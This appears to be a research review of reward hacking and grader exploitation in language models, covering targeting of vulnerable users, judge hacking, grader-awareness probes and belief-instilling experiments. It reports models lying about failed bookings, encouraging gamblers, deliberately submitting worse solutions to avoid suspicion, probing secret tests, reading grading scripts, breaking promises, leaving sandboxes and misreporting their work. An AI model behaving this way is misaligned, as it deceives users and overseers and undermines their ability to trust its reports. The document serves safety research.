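In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave poor ratings when they were told about the error, so the model learnt to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip. No user could see the tool's output, so the model could learn to lie without any information about the individual user.

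In another setting, users asked political questions, and the model learnt to agree strongly with whatever position the question implied. Its answers varied with the user's opinion, but as with other sycophancy, it only had to repeat the view already present in the question.

The setting most relevant to targeting was a therapy-style chat in which users described a temptation, such as gambling or going back to smoking. The researchers simulated two groups of users. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in, and the others did not. A short profile of each user in the prompt implied that vulnerable users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

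When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learnt to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the earlier numerical example, exploiting a group that small was hard because it required an extremely accurate cue and a lot of feedback. Here the researchers had written a different kind of profile for each group, so the cue was nearly perfect.

The choice of training examples may also have helped. The published procedure pools all conversations and keeps the top 6.25% as good examples. If encouraging a vulnerable user earned the highest scores, conversations with that 2% could make up nearly a third of them (2 ÷ 6.25 = 32%). A thumbs-up button might have the same effect if only delighted users press it.

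### A favourite colour is enough

Telling a model that a user is gullible comes close to telling it that she will approve of bad advice. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues, with half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learnt to target users who liked red faster than it had learnt to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

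This is rater type in its purest form, because a liking for red says nothing about what a person knows or believes.

In a harder version of the experiment, both groups of users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Telling users apart by their replies is harder than reading a label, but the model was still sorting them into only two types.

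If vulnerable users had been rare, the model given the weak cue would also have treated many more users harmfully by mistake. With equal groups, about 79% of the users it treated harmfully were vulnerable. If it treated each group harmfully at the same rate when only 2% of users were vulnerable, that figure would be about 7%, and most of the harmful replies would lose reward. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the size of the group, but they did not test the weak cue with the rare group, so their 2% result applies only to a clear cue.

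A model might have learnt more than the user's type, even though the task did not require it. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it often cited the user's character and claimed that encouragement was for her own good, although nobody had trained it to give such reasons. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model justified whatever training had rewarded, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its reply. In any case, the experiment could not have revealed whether the model tracked what users knew, because the two groups of users differed in temperament and neither had seen more of the facts than the other.

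The researchers tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing in standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This reduced the behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learnt to steer users away from making them, which is harder to spot.

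Ordinary tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change, and a model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The behaviour is targeted, so tests that leave out the cue don't trigger it.

These experiments all used simulated users. Harmful behaviour also emerged when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues think that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output. The exception is a rater who chats with the model before judging it, since her messages may reveal information about her.

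### Changing how much the grader can catch

More recent experiments vary the rater's ability from one training run to another. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems. The grader was another language model, which saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" when asked if the answer was correct. The model in training did not know which grader it had. These are results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on problems outside the training set:

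| Grader | Answers the grader accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest grader ended up accepting every answer from a model that got almost none right. Even the strongest grader accepted more answers, though the answers were no more accurate. One wrong answer that the strongest grader accepted was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

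When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller model's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so it might not have learned much from a better grader in that time. But training with the weak graders made its accuracy collapse.

A model this small is unlikely to have planned its answers around what a grader would overlook. In the study by Steele and colleagues, models six times as large usually failed to infer Carol's belief unless they had worked examples, although the tasks are very different. Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and grader, models tended to exploit the grader less when it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). With so few pairings, Wang could not separate this from the effect of the gap in ability between grader and model.

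*Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes how exploitation can start without any model of the grader. As *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) puts it, training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy happens to produce it and the grader rewards it. The training method, called GRPO, has the policy write several answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

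In a group of eight answers that each earn a reward of 1 or 0, each rewarded answer has an advantage of about 0.4 if seven are rewarded, and about 2.6 if only one is. On a problem too hard for the policy, a wrong answer that the grader accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, in which case training reinforces it strongly.

On this account, a policy won't exploit a blind spot it never stumbles on. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in graders. Policies took between 68 and 478 training steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to exploit. This looks more like trial and error than like a policy reasoning about what its grader rewards, although a policy might do some of both.

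Better graders reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), graders checked medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, a panel of stronger models rejected about 39% of the credit a weak grader gave for newly met criteria, and by the end it rejected roughly 25 percentage points more. Policies of three sizes showed the same pattern. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader improved and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with a strong grader kept improving. But *Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which the graders reasoned before judging, and the policy learnt outputs that fooled even the stronger model the researchers used as their standard.

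One can also change when the rater judges. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback only after the rater has seen a simulation of the output's consequences, and gives a theoretical argument that this generally reduces the problem. In the booking example, the user would rate the assistant after finding out whether she had a ticket, so lying about the error would no longer improve the rating from any user.

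None of these experiments includes two raters who have seen different things but otherwise look the same to the policy. Without that contrast, a policy can earn the same reward by recognising types of rater as by tracking what each rater has seen.

### How to separate type from access

The booking setting could provide a simple version of the missing contrast. Suppose half of the users can see the tool's output, and a line in the prompt states whether the current user can. Profiles and requests are otherwise identical. After training, the model will probably lie mainly to users who cannot see the error. But it might learn only that one phrase predicts good ratings for lies, as it could with a favourite colour, without connecting the phrase to what anyone has seen.

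Any description of what a rater has seen is also a surface cue, so a convincing test has to use descriptions that the model did not see in training. Suppose each section of the ten-section report contains a disappointing result, and raters prefer good news but reject a summary that contradicts something they have read. Training then rewards the model for falsifying sections the rater has not read. Every rater has the same profile and has read exactly five sections, which allows 252 reading patterns. The researchers train the model on 200 of these patterns and test it on the other 52. If a language model plays the rater, its prompt should contain only the five sections that rater has read, because a model told to ignore the others may use them anyway.

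The measure is how much more often the policy falsifies a section when the rater does not know what it says:

D = P(false claim | she does not know the section) − P(false claim | she knows it)

All the raters look alike apart from their reading, so a policy that recognises only familiar types of rater should have a D near zero on the 52 new patterns. A policy that has learnt one small rule per section will still have a positive D there. To detect this second policy, the test needs raters whose reading list doesn't match what they know, such as one whose copy of a section failed to load and one who read a colleague's full notes instead of the section. Rules based on the list predict the wrong choice for both raters, so D becomes negative.

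Separating access from belief also requires giving raters with the same reading list different rumours about the trial, such as a quick recovery or a lower death rate.

| What the policy uses | D on new reading patterns | D when the list misleads | Same pages, different rumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rater types | Near zero | Near zero | Same false claims |
| One rule per section | Positive | Negative | Same false claims |
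| Rater access | Positive | Positive | Same false claims |
| Rater belief | Positive | Positive | Claims that fit each rumour |

To catch a policy that only copies the rumour from the prompt, some raters should later learn that it was false.

These tests take few resources once the policy has been trained. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a 20% rate of false claims from a 10% rate takes about 200 summaries per condition. Training a second policy for comparison takes more. It would use the same reports, but with the reading lists shuffled among raters so that the lists don't predict approval. A language model may already adjust its writing to what a reader has seen, and the second policy would show how much of D comes from that tendency. If only the policy trained with accurate lists has a positive D when the list is misleading, training on approval has taught it to exploit what raters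 do not know.

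## Whether models in training represent their graders

The models in those experiments were mostly small, and each was trained on only a few tasks. A commercial model is trained on many kinds of task, and attending to the grader could earn it reward in most of them. Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens, because they would need checkpoints saved during training and often the model's activations. In 2026 Anthropic looked for signs of the grader in one model's activations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, changed what another model believed about its grader and measured the effect.

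### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a new model with different safeguards. Part of it concerns grader awareness, meaning signs that the model represents being graded. Anthropic looked for these signs in coding environments, which each pair a kind of programming task with a grading method.

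The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which learns to compress a model's activations into a short English description and rebuild them from it. Researchers can use it to read a phrase about what the activations at a single token seem to contain. Unlike a probe, which finds only what its designers trained it to find, these descriptions can cover anything.

In one transcript, the model was working on code whose stored history included the finished solution. The task did not prohibit looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded, copied from the solution and justified this as ordinary engineering. It did not mention the copying in its final report to the user. At the point where the model justified the copying, the tool's description was "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

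To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each transcript and checked the description of each for signs of a grader. A Claude model then read any descriptions with such signs, the text around them and a summary of the task. It judged whether the transcript showed grader awareness that the model being studied had not put into words, and which kind. Awareness is *nominal* if the model only notes that a grader exists, and *exploitative* if it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

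Sampling 50 tokens can miss a brief episode. If signs of a grader appeared at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 would include at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Likewise, if the tool invented a grader in 1% of its descriptions, about 40% of transcripts with no real awareness would contain a false sign, so the results depend heavily on the second check.

Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text. Anthropic had sorted its environments by the risk of "grader hacking", in which the model exploits a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were more common in the high-risk environments, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there.

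The Claude model that made the final decision had a summary of the environment, which may have made it more likely to see awareness where it expected it. The researchers also used a second method that did not depend on the model's judgement. They compared the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with those at the end of longer versions, such as one adding that a language model will grade the code's style. The difference gives a direction, and they measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens aligned with it.

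The match was closer in the high-risk environments, but this might only reflect what the tasks were about, since a task with a style grader may well mention style. Within those environments, the match was closer in the transcripts that the first method had classed as aware, which is harder to explain that way. Anthropic found no sign of grader awareness with a third method, which splits activations into many separate features, and suspects that the features were unsuitable or that it interpreted them badly.

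Grader awareness also rose during training in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A separate monitor checked only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines that the task had never given. It flagged transcripts more often as training went on, but flagged far fewer than the activation-based measure did. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of the grader awareness.

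All of these measurements come from a version of the model that differed in important ways from the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be invented. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a grader, not that it reasons about the grader or acts on that reasoning.

### Similar signs in other models

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects related observations from Anthropic's earlier cards, alongside examples from OpenAI's models. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check,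 and adjusted their output accordingly.

An activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The monitor for Mythos 5 worked differently, so the figure cannot show whether awareness grew from one model to the next.

OpenAI's models sometimes sought information about how they were graded. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Some checkpoints of o3 searched for the grading script and read it. In one evaluation, the user asked for a random odd number, but the checkpoint answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

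Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, but they also report rates. On evaluations designed to reveal this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Here too, the grader seems to influence the models more than their written reasoning shows.

### Suppressing grader awareness

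A model might represent its grader without that representation affecting its behavior. To test for an effect, Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness while it worked in the high-risk environments. The researchers built three steering directions from pairs of sentences like those described above, and a control direction from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely declined.

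They counted three habits in what the model wrote to the user:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering against grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the model's reward, most of all when the steering direction targeted exploiting a judge through style. Some of that reward therefore depended on the model's representation of its grader.

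Steering changed how the model presented its work much more than it changed the solutions, though Anthropic did not measure the other effects precisely. The three habits resemble the short paragraphs and confident tone that the rater of the drug report happened to like. They could mislead a reader who takes the model's claim to have obeyed as evidence that it did, but the experiment did not test whether anyone was misled.

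Grader awareness was low in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding. If the habits depended entirely on awareness, they should mostly disappear outside training. To investigate, the researchers made some training prompts resemble real use by rewriting the user's message to sound more natural and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must also encourage the habits.

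Anthropic did not find these results worrying, and suppressing grader awareness caused no serious increase in misbehaviour. A more informative test of exploitation would steer the model towards grader awareness and measure whether it cheats more, but Anthropic does not report one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues started from behaviour instead. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward hacking is different and means exploiting flaws in the reward. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither implies the other. A model might always skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model might behave well because it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

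Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking. When a grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer give the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers had to make the model believe that the grader and the developer disagreed.

The researchers could have stated the disagreement in the prompt, but capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its answer favoured the users, but the answer alone would have been misleading because the model's reasoning was about the grader.

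The researchers put the belief into the model's parameters instead. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, training manuals and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained the model under study on these documents as if they were ordinary text, a method called *synthetic document finetuning*. They left out any description of how AI models behaved, because the model could have copied that behaviour without taking any grader into account.

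At first, the researchers changed only one party's supposed preference at a time, and this failed. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, over longer for-loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In one early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

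The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature *f* and that another party, *D*, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

grader gap = rate of *f* (grader prefers *f*, *D* prefers the opposite) − rate of *f* (grader prefers the opposite, *D* prefers *f*)

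If the first copy wrote comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed *D* would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

Percentages make some gaps look too small. A feature that a model already uses 90% of the time has little room to increase. For most comparisons the researchers therefore used log odds:

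log-odds gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% is about 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% is about 0.4.

### From quotation marks to broken promises

The first experiments used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping when one occurs. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which was included for comparison because it has little relevance to a coding model.

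Four parties make six pairs. With three features and two directions for each pair, the researchers had to train 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. They did this for four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

Averaged over the evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairs that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairs changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two of the other evaluations, and the researchers do not know why.

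Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then has to break its word to complete the job. One copy of each checkpoint had learnt that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learnt the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

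| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last two columns follow from the first two, and each rate comes from about 300 runs. A second task, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

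The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% is not dishonesty that the documents created. Documents about a grader that rewards completion left the rate roughly unchanged, while those about a grader that rewards honesty cut it to 9%. The copy that kept its promises also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed, so it was honest despite what it took to be its developer's wishes.

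On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent, regardless of who was supposed to favour it. This is another reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

Nobody knows in advance whether a commercial model favours its grader, so testing o3 alone cannot validate the method. Højmark and colleagues therefore made three test models from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. With the grader set against users, for example, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions.

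On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users had a weaker effect than the other two kinds of training, though it did move the model towards users. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. It also implies that the sign of a gap is less reliable than a change in the gap.

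Two models that the researchers had not trained provided a better check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded them for passing tests in coding tasks, and they had learnt to edit the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for its version of Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer.

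Redwood had independently formed the impression that the first model had learnt to seek reward more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest both models had learnt something more general than that trick.

The gap between the grader and users might grow only because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. The flat results for pairs without the grader do not fully exclude this. If a model slightly favoured the grader from the start, better recall would widen that gap but make no difference between two parties that the model weighs equally. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none accounts for the growth.

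The invented preferences may also have differed in how believable they were. A grader that checks quotation marks is more plausible than a chief executive who insists on them. This difference could exaggerate the gap at every checkpoint, but it could not easily explain why the gap grew, since every checkpoint learnt from the same documents.

The missing safety training limits the conclusion more seriously. The 87% comes from a checkpoint partway through one training run, and the released o3 had much more training of other kinds. More safety training might teach a model to put the developer's wishes first, or it might teach the model what the graders reward during safety training. The two outcomes would look alike until the grader's preferences changed. The released gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader by 33 points without modification, which suggests that ordinary training does not remove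 the tendency. But that figure is for a point of coding style, where little is at stake.

The method may also stop working. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times to get reliable results, so for a new model a gap of zero could mean either that it ignores the grader or that the documents failed. A more capable model might also notice that its new beliefs conflict with the rest of what it has learnt, though the researchers found no clear sign of this in the study's transcripts.

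This experiment did not examine activations, so it shows that behaviour follows beliefs about the grader but not where a model holds those beliefs. Anthropic's study found a representation of the grader, but with only modest effects. The two results are reasonably compatible, but nobody has yet applied both methods to the same model.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

A much easier experiment is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports trying this on Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The task was a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. The added sentence stated that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour.

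| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work. The author calls them very tentative and, after a reader's comment, changed the post's title, which had described Fable 5.2 as paranoid.

Even if the result holds up, it does not show which belief changed. From the line, the model could learn that someone was measuring its behaviour, but not what they would reward. Fable 5.2 may have assumed that the benchmark rewards honesty, taken the line as a reminder to behave, or suspected a trap. Højmark and colleagues could separate such explanations because their two copies learnt opposite preferences from matched documents. This test used one sentence with no opposite version, so all three explanations predict the same drop.

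The line may not always be necessary, because newer models often suspect a test without being told. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, the model's activations appeared to link awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

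Improvements in behaviour are harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic tested its models in over 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of the drop from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 could come from recognising the test. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, with a lower score for test awareness, so a model does not seem to need the highest level of awareness to behave well there.

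Evaluation awareness also differs from grader awareness. A model can represent its situation as a likely test without representing how anyone will score it, and it can adjust to a grader during training without representing whether the situation is real.

### What a grader wants and what it can see

These studies examine whether a grader is present, whether a test is under way, or what a grader rewards, but none varies what the grader can see. The late o3 checkpoint is good evidence of *preference tracking*, in which behaviour changes with what the model believes the grader rewards. Exploiting a particular grader's blind spot may require *knowledge tracking*, in which behaviour changes with what the grader has seen, can check or wrongly believes.

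A policy can track a grader's preferences without tracking what the grader knows. Suppose two graders of the drug report both reward accuracy, but one of them stopped reading at page 100. A policy that tracks only preferences treats them alike, while one that also tracks knowledge can make false claims about the trial only to the one who stopped early.

In the promise experiment, the documents stated what the grader rewarded, so the model only had to recall this and act on it. GPT-4 needed similar help with the transparent containers. With the two graders of the drug report, the policy would have the more difficult task of inferring what each grader will reward from what that grader can see.

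The same method could test knowledge tracking. Every document would describe graders that reward honest and complete work, and users who read everything and want it to be accurate. One copy of the model would learn that graders run the code but never open the written report that comes with it. The other copy would learn that they read the report closely. The equivalent of the grader gap would then be

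visibility gap = P(false claim in the report | graders do not read it) − P(false claim in the report | graders read it)

A positive gap would mean that the model misreports more when it thinks the grader will not look. The documents must never mention that false reports go unpunished, because if they did, the model could succeed by preference tracking alone. In a harder version, the documents would give only a cause, such as grading software that drops every attached file, and the model would have to infer what the grader misses.

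A few transcripts come close to this kind of reasoning. In one run of the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint considered admitting that it could not finish. It noted that the grader runs unit tests, and that those tests would fail and the grader would therefore fail it too. It then made the promise and broke it. The checkpoint was reasoning about how the grader checks work, but it did not mention that unit tests cannot detect a broken promise.

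Claude Mythos Preview came closer when it handed in the worse solution. In its stated reason, the model considered both that a checker would not know it had seen the answers and that a perfect score might lead the checker to guess. This is the clearest case here of a model fitting an output to what someone else does not know. But it is a single episode, and there was no comparison with a checker who already knew about the leak.

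The last case involved a human reader. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of environments, an automated grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. On a quick reading, the model's account of those solutions was convincing enough that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used. The account would have misled anyone who didn't check the code, so the model need not have known anything about this particular reader.
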